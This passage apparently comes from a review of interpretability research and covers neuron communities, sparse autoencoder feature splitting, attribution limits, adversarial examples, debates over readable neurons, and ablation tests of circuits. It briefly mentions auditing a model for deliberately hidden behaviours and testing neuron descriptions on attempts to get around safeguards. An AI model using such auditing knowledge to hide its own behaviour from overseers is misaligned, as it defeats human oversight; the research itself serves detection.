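For each prompt, they listed the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. They then built a graph connecting neurons that appeared together in these lists much more often than their separate frequencies would predict. They used an algorithm to divide the graph into closely connected communities and kept those with up to 128 neurons. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which were among the top five in their layer on more than a fifth of all prompts.

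A connection in this graph shows only that two neurons tend to matter on the same prompts. Shilov and colleagues therefore tested the communities on another ten million prompts. A community passed on a prompt if, for some set of its layers:

- removing the community's neurons changed the predictions substantially;
- removing all the MLP neurons in those layers, except the "always on" ones, also changed them substantially, so the layers mattered for this prompt;
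- keeping only the community and the "always on" neurons in those layers changed the predictions little.

The tests measured the changes with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. The first two required a divergence of at least 0.7, and the last allowed at most 0.2.

One community makes words that begin with a vowel more likely after "an". Given "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", but removing the community changes it to "crucial". Shilov and colleagues tested six of the community's neurons, each in a different layer, on 8,000 randomly chosen prompts ending in the article "an".

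| Change made in the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 |
| Remove all MLP neurons except four "always on" ones | 3.15 |
| Keep only the six neurons and the four "always on" ones | 0.053 |

Those layers contain 86,016 MLP neurons. For this purpose, six of them and the four "always on" neurons could replace nearly all the rest. Removing six random neurons usually made almost no difference.

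The researchers then tried every combination of the six neurons on 100 prompts where the group had passed the tests, again keeping only the "always on" neurons alongside them. The average divergence was 4.56 with none of the six, 0.06 with all six, and between 0.06 and 0.07 with any one missing. The strongest neuron alone reduced the divergence to 0.68, but the other five did about as well without it as all six did together. Removing several at once raised the divergence substantially, to 2.20 for one set of three.

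Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. No single one of these neurons explains why the model chose a word starting with a vowel, because on most such prompts the model would have done so without it. But the group as a whole has a short, plain description, so looking for groups solves the problem, at least here. Other groups are less redundant. In one that copies words from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

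Most of the model's computation is outside these groups. The groups explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3 percent of the held-out prompts, at least four layers on 8.7 percent, and at least twelve on 3.3 percent. Even on these prompts the explanation is partial, because attention and all the other layers keep running. When the researchers shuffled neurons between groups, the shuffled groups still explained at least one layer on about 3 percent of prompts, so some of the successes probably don't depend on which neurons were grouped together.

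A language model classified several thousand of the communities by function. It labeled 42 percent as completing common phrases, such as "each other", and fewer than 4 percent as retrieving facts or computing something. The method seems to find mostly routine parts of language, which differ greatly from the reasoning behind a diagnosis or a loan decision. It may also miss many groups, because it analyzes only the last token and, at any one setting, assigns each neuron to a single community.

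### How finely to divide a concept

Shilov and colleagues had to choose how finely to divide their graph. They combined six settings because the best single one explained only 5.7 percent of prompts.

Researchers make a similar choice when they set the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. A small dictionary may have one feature for base64, a way of writing computer files as text. A larger one may have separate features for letters in base64, digits in base64, and base64 that encodes ordinary text, a pattern called feature splitting.

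Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether a large enough dictionary would contain a unique and complete set of units that can't be broken down further. They moved features between dictionaries of different sizes, most of them trained on GPT-2, a small language model. Some features from the larger dictionaries improved the smaller ones, which must have been missing information. Others mostly repeated what the smaller dictionary already contained, divided up differently. The researchers also trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary, and it broke a feature for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

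Large dictionaries combine concepts as well as splitting them. With three colours and three shapes, a dictionary of six entries can describe a blue square with two active entries, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have an entry for each combination, so it needs only one active entry. Because training penalises activity, it favours the nine combinations even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

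The same penalty can leave gaps in a feature that appears to have a clear meaning. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Chanin and colleagues on Google's Gemma 2 2B, in which a feature for words beginning with S did not respond to "short". A separate feature for "short" also carried the first-letter information, so one fewer entry had to be active. Chanin and colleagues showed mathematically that this can lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, even when the network stores the two concepts in perpendicular directions. The tool causes this gap, and a better training method might avoid it.

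Splitting can also come from dictionary learning itself. Shi and colleagues report a test by Makelov and colleagues in which the data came from only two clusters, yet a random dictionary with 1,000 entries scored better than the best dictionary with two. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning inevitably splits hierarchies. So the loss of a general base64 feature in a larger dictionary is poor evidence that the network lacks a general concept of base64.

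When a concept is split across several features, each feature may look less important than the whole concept. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) tested features by what the model's weights do with them. In one test of whether features specialise in directing attention, 54 percent passed in a Gemma 2 model but 10 percent passed in Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama dictionary was larger, and the paper suggests splitting as one possible reason for the difference, since each feature would then represent only part of its concept.

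Leask and colleagues trained two dictionaries of the same size from different random starting points, and 94 percent of the features in one had a close match in the other, so dictionary features are not arbitrary. But better training cannot settle whether to describe a picture as "blue" and "square" or as "blue square". Somebody checking whether a model treats blue objects differently needs a separate feature for blue, while somebody looking for a particular road sign may prefer the combination. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

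Language models can represent some concepts as a connected shape rather than as separate pieces, with the days of the week around a circle or years along a curve. Shi and colleagues report that, in work by Bhalla and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, dictionaries covered the curve for years with many local features, some for particular decades and others for the last digit. The year 1984 might activate one feature for the 1980s and another for years ending in 4. Both labels would be correct, but a reader couldn't tell from them that the model places years in order along a curve.

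A factor with an ordinary name can still be hard to describe if its effect depends on context. In the loan network, one extra unit of income adds 2.5 to the score when both hidden units are active, 2 when only unit 1 is active, and 0.5 when only unit 2 is active. The effect of income therefore has three correct values, and their average could be wrong for every applicant.

### Many weak factors

Suppose a loan score starts at 2.5 and loses 0.01 for each of 300 minor details in the applicant's record. It ends at −0.5, and the lender refuses the loan. No single detail made the difference, because without it the score would still have been −0.49. Removing any 50 would bring the score to zero and reverse the decision, but there are enormously many sets of 50, and none is more correct than the others. A list of ten reasons would cover only a thirtieth of the total deduction.

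Learned groups of factors are even harder to describe when the factors tend to occur together, as income and tax payments do. SHAP, a popular method, takes the difference between one prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the inputs. It reveals the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the expected prediction.

Suppose a model's score is the applicant's income, which can always be calculated exactly from the tax the applicant paid. The average score is 2 and this applicant's is 3, so there is one point of credit to divide.

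| Order | Credit for income | Credit for tax |
|---|---|---|
| Income first, then tax | 1 | 0 |
| Tax first, then income | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

One version of SHAP gives tax half the credit, although the model never uses it. Another version, which changes each input without adjusting the others to match, would give all the credit to income. Dividing the credit makes sense if it describes what can be inferred from the inputs, while the second result makes sense as a description of the model's arithmetic. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) describes how knowing one correlated input changes what to expect of the others, which changes how SHAP assigns the credit.

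Correlation also affects which weights a network learns. If two inputs are nearly interchangeable, a model can rely on either and predict about equally well, and chance events in training may determine which one it uses. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of such inputs by importance can have all of these properties:

- **Faithful:** it reflects how much the model relies on each input.
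- **Stable:** it stays the same if someone retrains the model with a different random seed.
- **Complete:** it ranks every input, without ties.

A short proof uses two equally good credit models, one relying more on income and the other more on the ratio of debt to income. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and the ratio first for the other, so it isn't stable. Using the same order for both would be unfaithful to one of them, and declaring a tie would make the ranking incomplete.

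Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. They write that when a model is retrained 20 times, income and the debt ratio can each rank first about half the time. Averaging SHAP values over at least 25 models reduced reversals to under 1 percent, but two inputs that are truly interchangeable end up tied.

Under the theorem, a ranking can still be true of one particular model. If the lender's model relies on income, then income accurately explains why it gave this applicant a low score. But another training run on the same data might have produced a model that refused the applicant for a different main reason. Averaging over 25 models removes that chance, but the average also describes 24 models that had no part in the decision. Better tools for reading weights can't resolve this, because the data don't single out one of the factors.

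### Combinations without names

A network may also use a single, well-defined quantity that nobody has a word for, like the mixture of debt, years and income in unit 2 of the loan network. The unit's value is 1 both for the first applicant, who had an income of 3, a debt of 2 and one year at the address, and for someone with an income of 4, no debt and six years at the address. Few people would group these two applicants together, but the unit contributes the same amount to both their scores. It can't be separated into simpler concepts, because the output layer uses only the combined value. The unit's formula describes it exactly, while a label such as "risk" would leave out most of what it does.

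A formula with three inputs is readable, but an image classifier takes thousands of pixels as input. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that image classifiers use predictive patterns that people can't see. They assigned each training picture a new class and altered its pixels, too slightly for people to notice, until a classifier put it in that class. Pictures altered to fool a classifier in this way are called adversarial examples. A picture that still clearly showed a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained new classifiers on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

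| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on part of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with a random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with the same new class for every picture of a given class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give about 10 percent accuracy. The last row is the most convincing because the visible features in those training pictures consistently pointed to the wrong class. The new classifiers could have learned the right classes only from the tiny alterations, which must therefore contain patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures.

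Some adversarial examples don't depend on such patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also describes "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes Ilyas and colleagues' account but agrees that the patterns look like noise and mean nothing to people.

If superposition were behind the problem, better tools might help. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports that in toy models with 100 features and 20 hidden units, changing the amount of superposition changed how easy the models were to fool, and making them more robust changed the amount of superposition. A small alteration to the input can push many overlapping features in the same direction, so that the effects add up. Shi and colleagues consider how common this is in real networks an open question.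 Overlap in one classifier also doesn't readily explain how a new classifier could learn to recognise ordinary pictures from the alterations.

People may be able to see some of these patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people matched classifiers' labels for some adversarial pictures more often than chance. It also asks whether people would use the patterns in their own categories if they could recognise them. For example, a faint texture might reliably predict the label "cat" but be unrelated to what people mean by the word.

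Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on such patterns, explanations can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model, so they propose building human assumptions into training. When they filtered the invisible patterns out of the training pictures, the resulting classifier was much harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary pictures.

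## Are individual neurons more readable than researchers believed?

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders replace a network's own neurons with separately trained units. Researchers turned to them because they had concluded that most neurons were unreadable. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this conclusion was a mistake. Cammarata, now at Goodfire, had helped establish the earlier view while at OpenAI. If he is right, researchers can study a network's own neurons directly, without first training a second network to interpret them.

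### The neuron for cats and cars

The best-known evidence for the earlier view came from InceptionV1, an image classifier that many of the first interpretability studies used. One of its neurons responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's introductory article *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual interpretation, that nobody could find a feature shared by cats and cars that would explain these responses. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret.

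Neurons in language models looked no more readable. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated neurons from a small one-layer model. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started used GPT-4 to write short descriptions of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the descriptions, or 1.7 percent, captured more than half of the variation in their neuron's activity. Cammarata calls this measure the project's most generous.

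Superposition seemed to explain these results. In Cammarata's summary of the theory, the network could have combined its features in many almost equally good ways. Knowing that a neuron responds to cats would then reveal almost nothing about what else it responds to.

### A second look at InceptionV1

Cammarata now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an MIT Technology Review article about the essay. People can find some shared shape in almost any two objects, so the resemblance alone is weak evidence. A stronger test would check whether the neuron also responds to V shapes in pictures without cats or cars.

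A comment on the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes how researchers could mistake one concept for several. Suppose part of a model tracks entropy, a physical quantity related to disorder, and the researcher studying it knows little physics. Its activity rises when a system gets warmer, but also when two separate gases mix. The researcher might conclude that it tracks two unrelated things, while a physicist would recognise both as increases in entropy.

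The standard example of superposition in a real network also came from InceptionV1. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature in this combination of neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads the combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the structure this would require. Toy models still show that networks can store features this way, but this circuit is no longer good evidence that InceptionV1 did.

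Cammarata then retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with newer architectural changes that other researchers had designed to help deep layers learn. In the retrained network, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small version had one neuron for many kinds of car, and larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. This doesn't fit the idea that a shortage of neurons forces unrelated things together, which would make the smallest versions the most confusing.

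This is the essay's best evidence about image models, because the two theories predict different results. What counts as "easy to interpret" is a matter of judgement, but Cammarata has put the network online so others can check.

The effect of architecture may also explain a contrary result. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the neurons of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, with its principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Each component mixes many neurons. The explanations based on neurons were less complete and less interpretable. AlexNet is older than the changes Cammarata credits, so both findings could be right. If so, readable neurons would result from certain designs and not be a general property of neural networks.

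### Neurons that grow branches

Cammarata explains most of the remaining confusing neurons with a pattern he calls recursive generalization, in which the set of things a neuron responds to expands during training, the way a branch grows smaller branches. One neuron in a language model responded first to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it combined two unrelated things. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 in its original form and followed the least readable neurons he could find. They too were expanding to respond to things close to what they already responded to.

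The finished neuron still responds to both "iy" and "do it yourself", so anyone explaining one of the model's answers has to check which of them was present. But if neurons develop this way, the things a neuron responds to are related, and researchers may be able to work out the connection.

To estimate how common readable neurons are, Cammarata counted the positive and negative activations of each neuron separately. Many current language models use a design called SwiGLU, in which a neuron's activation is a product:

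activation = SiLU(g) × u

Here g and u are two weighted sums of the numbers in the residual stream, and SiLU is a smooth approximation of the positive part. g works as a gate. When g is 3, the activation is about 5.7 if u is 2 and about −5.7 if u is −2. When g is −3, the gate is almost closed, and the activation is only about −0.3 if u is 2.

The neuron then multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the stream. A negative activation therefore pushes the stream in the opposite direction from a positive one and can have a different meaning. Cammarata calls the two signs the neuron's poles.

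In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and his colleagues estimated that about 90 percent of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7 percent have two related functions, and the researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including the Chinese model Kimi K3.

These percentages depend on how strong an activation must be to count. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic, and weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines of the period. Another responds strongly to Donald Trump, and weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Lowering that threshold adds these related subjects to the list of things each neuron responds to.

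Researchers can also set a threshold in different ways. If a neuron's highest activation is 10, a threshold at half the maximum would include only activations over 5. A threshold at the top 1 percent might include activations of 0.5 if the neuron is seldom active. Percentiles are more common, but Cammarata prefers to base the threshold on each neuron's range.

Faulty tools can also change the count. One tool listed "unrelated jobs" for the Titanic neuron because it used only the preceding text, but in many of those cases the next word was "boat". When Cammarata examined small samples more closely and considered only strong activations, about 97 percent of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He warns against relying on any single score, and says he kept one in the essay because early reviewers felt lost without it.

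The 1.7 and 90 percent figures come from different models and use different standards, so the rise from one to the other doesn't measure progress. OpenAI required a description to account for most of the variation in a neuron's activity, while Cammarata asks whether a neuron has one main job. His standard also depends more on personal judgment, because someone has to decide whether two things are related.

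*Neurons Speak in Ranges*, however, found that even the neurons in language models that were most important for a particular concept consistently responded to other concepts too. But the activations for different concepts tended to fall in ranges with little overlap. A neuron might, for example, have activations near 8 for one concept and near 3 for another. Part of the disagreement may be about thresholds, since a researcher who counted only the strongest activations would conclude that this neuron responds to one concept rather than two.

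### Testing the descriptions

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, wrote a companion paper to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). It tested neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in ways that depend less on personal judgement.

They first tested how many neurons the model needs for each token. They kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's selected experts and set the rest to zero. This removed 92.2 percent of the activations but raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. If the original loss were 2, the model would give the correct next token about 6 percent less probability. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme activations, above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, so a description that covers only those activations may leave out little of what the neuron does.

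Next, Tigges and colleagues counted how many roles each neuron has. For each case in which a neuron activated, they traced which earlier parts of the network drove it and which later parts used its output. They then grouped the cases into "modes" by the similarity of these connections, rather than by whether the texts look alike to people. Two texts on different subjects can therefore belong to the same mode if the neuron has the same role in both. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. For example, one neuron's main mode was for Colorado, and it also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

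Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each. Tigges and colleagues tested whether another model could use the descriptions in three tasks:

- **Detection.** The model predicted whether a neuron would respond to a passage, and was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** The model estimated a neuron's activation at each token, in the range where the neuron is highly active. Using these estimates in place of the real activations undid 73 percent of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that could be undone.
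- **Writing.** The model wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is fairly easy, because a random passage is unlikely to be about anything close to the neuron's subject. The description "Colorado" could pass even if the neuron responded equally to Utah. Simulation is harder because the estimates have to be good enough for the rest of the network to use. The score means that if removing a neuron raises the loss by 1 unit, and at most 0.8 of that can be undone, the simulation would undo about 0.58. The writing test is also strong evidence, since a description that only summarised known examples would be unlikely to produce more extreme ones.

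Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic. They claim only that a neuron's important activations serve a few functions, which a short description can cover.

The results may also depend on the texts used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post by testingthewaters (2026), points out that a major reason for studying networks from the inside is to anticipate their behaviour in unfamiliar situations. It suggests testing the descriptions on random words, strange tokens that make models malfunction, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes that an explanation should help someone predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt would. For example, describing a neuron as "Colorado" adds little when the prompt is obviously about Colorado.

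### What a neuron adds to the output

Most of the early studies described neurons by the texts that activate them. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic instead examined what neurons add to the stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they used the J-lens to convert each neuron's fixed list of numbers into words, then tested these interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

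One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes the word "John" more likely in two unrelated facts, one about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. The texts that activate the neuron have little in common, and an earlier automated description of them doesn't mention "John", but the neuron's output is the same in both cases. This output occurs when the neuron's activation is negative, so a study of only positive activations would miss it.

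Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. But a neuron counted as adding one concept can still have more than one role. The "John" neuron, for example, helps recall facts about both software and the Bible. Someone who knew only that it was active could tell which word it favoured but not which fact the model was using.

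They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes neurons in different parts of a network easier to compare. Researchers had expected such comparisons to be difficult because the stream seemed to represent things differently from layer to layer.

Researchers usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, which agrees with earlier evidence that no single neuron stores a fact. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons and still be readable, although an explanation that names only one of them will be incomplete.

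### How many neurons one token needs

All of the sparsity figures in the Goodfire paper come from one model. Later in November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reported the same kind of test on 17 dense models and 6 mixtures of experts, all open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9 percent and measured how many neurons each model had to keep at each token.

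In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed many more of them. The number needed also rose with model size in the other families.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
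|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Even in the largest Gemma 3 model, the share is nearly three times the 7.8 percent that Tigges and colleagues kept. Part of the gap arises because they left untouched, and didn't count, their model's "shared expert", a group of neurons that processes every token. Counting those neurons too, inneratom-ai found that the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under the Goodfire rule. If all the active neurons are ranked together, 12 percent must be kept to stay within the same loss.

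Mixtures of experts may also make neurons look more specialised than they are. If the routing layer sends an expert mostly one kind of token, that expert's neurons have few chances to respond to anything else. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens by ordinary clustering instead of the model's own routing, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from sorting the tokens. This may not be true of Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is, and inneratom-ai had not yet tested that model.

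The 90 percent estimate is compatible with these results, because a model can need many neurons that each have a clear function. The inneratom-ai researchers plan a separate study of how many neurons they can label. But the results weaken the case for ignoring all but the strongest activations. That case rests largely on evidence from a mixture-of-experts model, while Qwen3-32B, the model behind the 90 percent estimate, is dense. Dense models seem to depend on a larger share of their neurons at each token, including some that are only moderately active.

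### From readable neurons to a readable network

Neurons can be readable even if there is superposition elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because information in the stream has to be compressed more. Each block usually has four neurons for every number in the stream, so a model with 50 blocks has 200 neurons per number, all adding their outputs to the same stream.

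Linsefors also argues that overlap everywhere would create too much noise, and that the network would probably lose more by correcting the errors than it gained from the overlap. The other evidence comes from VPD, Goodfire's method for splitting weights into simple pieces, which found fewer active pieces in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If each layer were doing far more jobs than it has neurons, we would expect VPD to find more pieces. This result is from one small model, and Linsefors limits the claim to well-trained networks that are close to full capacity.

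If Linsefors is right, the connections between neurons will be harder to read than the neurons themselves. The interference weights that Turner and colleagues described in the Transformer Circuits Thread make connections between learned features hard to read too. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights went unused across millions of tokens because the two features they connected were never active together. A researcher with correct labels for both features could see a strong connection and infer a mechanism that doesn't exist.

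The transistors in Jonas and Kording's processor are also readable, since each is just a switch. A label such as "Colorado" is more informative than "switch" because it identifies a subject, but it doesn't show how the model uses Colorado to reach an answer.

The number of neurons is another obstacle. At five seconds per description, reading about the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for one token would take roughly 400 hours. Readable neurons would help most with narrower questions, most of which should require far fewer neurons. Arora and colleagues needed on the order of a hundred to account for a choice between "is" and "are", because they were explaining one preference rather than the model's whole prediction.

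Several researchers doubted that the essay changed much more than this. Three weeks before the companion paper appeared, Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier, according to *Media Monitor*. The companion paper's measurements partly answer the complaint that the essay was a hunch, but they don't show how thousands of neurons combine.

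Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the leading models. He thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His figure doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90 percent, which counts neurons with one main job. Researchers could know the main job of most neurons and still be unable to explain how those neurons together produce a model's output.

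Cammarata told the magazine that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. The six neurons that Shilov and colleagues described for words after "an" are one such combination. They can substitute for one another, which would not be clear from even a good label for each neuron.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said the work was interesting but did not significantly change the big picture. His team had already moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, as they explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). They now choose specific problems that matter for AI safety and measure whether their methods help.

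Neurons do reasonably well by that standard. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used individual neurons to detect harmful text without any training or labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Strengthening chosen neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. Comparing neurons before and after further training also helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in a model.

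## How can anyone tell that a readable account is true?

A label such as "Colorado" for a neuron, or a diagram that leads from Dallas to Texas to Austin, can be easy to read but wrong. Researchers can check whether a label predicts when the part is active, whether a behaviour disappears when they remove, or ablate, the part, and whether the behaviour survives when they keep only the parts included in the account. The hardest test is to search for ablations that break the account. Many accounts pass the easier tests but fail the harder ones.

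### Labels that predict activity

The usual way to label a neuron is to collect the texts that activate it most and look for something they share. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this for BERT, an early language model from Google, using sentences from four collections. Although the network stayed the same, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 had different themes depending on the collection. Among questions from the website Quora, they asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described events and began with a date. In the novels, they described somebody taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase.

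Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set came from a neuron, a random mixture of neurons, or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets from neurons, 82 percent of those from random mixtures, and 14 percent of the random draws. Each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average across the four collections. A clear pattern is therefore poor evidence that a neuron has one meaning, or that it is a more natural unit than a random mixture.

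The study's "neurons" were individual numbers in the output of BERT's last layer, not hidden MLP units, so it doesn't contradict Cammarata's claims about those units. But part of the cause applies to any neuron. Each collection covers a narrow range of language, and similar sentences have similar activations, so a neuron's top ten sentences from one collection often resemble each other whatever the neuron does. Anyone who labels a neuron from a single collection can therefore make the same mistake.

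A label can also correctly describe when a part of the network is active without revealing anything about what the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. The copies had learned nothing and couldn't predict text. Another language model labeled 100 features from each autoencoder. Given texts with some tokens marked, it then used each label to judge whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the feature.

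For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. When Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each token's list of numbers, the scores fell almost to chance, so the test wasn't simply too easy. In the smallest models, the random copies scored lower than the trained ones.

The scores did not reflect a difference between the two sets of features. Features in the random copies tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while those in the later layers of the trained models responded to more varied tokens. Even a random network processes the same word similarly each time, so "responds to the word 'the'" can accurately describe one of its features. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with those from a random network.

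### Removing parts, and keeping only some

To find out whether a network uses a part, researchers have to change something. Barez and colleagues define two scores for a set of parts and a behaviour:

necessity = 1 − (performance without the parts ÷ performance of the full model)

sufficiency = performance with only those parts ÷ performance of the full model

The ablations of the loan network showed that a unit can be necessary for refusing one applicant but not another. Sufficiency has a different weakness, because an account that names neither unit still reproduces every refusal. With both units off, the score is always −1.5 and the network refuses everyone. Arora and colleagues avoided this problem in their grammar experiments by subtracting the preference that remained when all neurons were set to their averages.

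Ablation can make an important part look unimportant if other parts can do the same job, as with the six neurons that make words beginning with a vowel more likely after "an". It can also make a part look more relevant than it is. Braun and colleagues found an example in their four-block language model, which predicted the closing bracket ">" after "< u , v" with a probability of 0.547. Removing nearly all the relevant attention output pieces in the last block lowered this only to 0.498. Removing the one remaining piece destroyed the prediction, probably because much of the network, not just bracket prediction, depends on that piece to help set the normal size of activations.

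Barez and colleagues therefore recommend removing the same number of randomly chosen parts for comparison, and measuring the effect on other behaviours too. If an ablation lowers performance by 0.4 on the target behaviour and by 0.05 on each of two others, its specificity is 0.4 divided by the total drop of 0.5, or 0.8. They write that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time, and that it typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variation in a behaviour.

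### Ablations chosen to break the account

A sufficiency test normally switches off everything outside the account, so it can miss omitted parts that counteract each other or the parts left on.

Braun and colleagues looked for the smallest set of pieces their model needs to continue "The princess lost" with "her". They found six, in two paths. One path carries the fact that a princess is female forward to the word "lost", and the other detects the verb and makes a pronoun more likely. This is the kind of account people hope for, and it also works for "The lady lost". But with only these six pieces, "her" has a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 in the full model. That difference is a warning sign, because an accurate account of a model should also reproduce its uncertainty.

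Next, they restored the unnamed pieces at strengths anywhere from zero to full, first choosing the strengths at random and then searching briefly for the most damaging combination. They repeated both tests with a set of 150 pieces they had selected using such searches.

| Pieces outside the account | Probability of "her" with six pieces | Probability of "her" with 150 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| All off | 0.895 | 1.000 |
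| Partly on, at random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Partly on, in the most damaging combination found | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six pieces can produce "her", but the account leaves out whatever suppresses other continuations. Random ablations didn't reveal this omission, and a set of 14 pieces selected with random ablations failed the adversarial test just as badly.

One objection is that the model never runs with its parts at such odd strengths, so an account can fail the test because of situations that don't occur. The bracket example partly answers this objection because it includes removing pieces from the original model. Removing the attention output pieces in the second block at "v" cut the original model's probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015, so the model clearly relies on them. Removing the same pieces from the reduced model left the probability at about 1 when all unnamed pieces were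 off, but it fell to 0.021 with the adversarial ablations. The ordinary sufficiency test would therefore have led a researcher to discard pieces that the model needs.

Braun and colleagues think this problem probably affects much of the published work on circuits, since most of it doesn't use adversarial tests. Their evidence comes from a few prompts and one small model, so we don't know how many published circuits would fail. Whether an account passes also depends on how hard someone searches for failures. The searches here took only four steps, and even the 150-piece account lost some accuracy.

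### Several accounts that fit equally well

Two conflicting accounts of a network might both pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a", and the question is which one the network uses.

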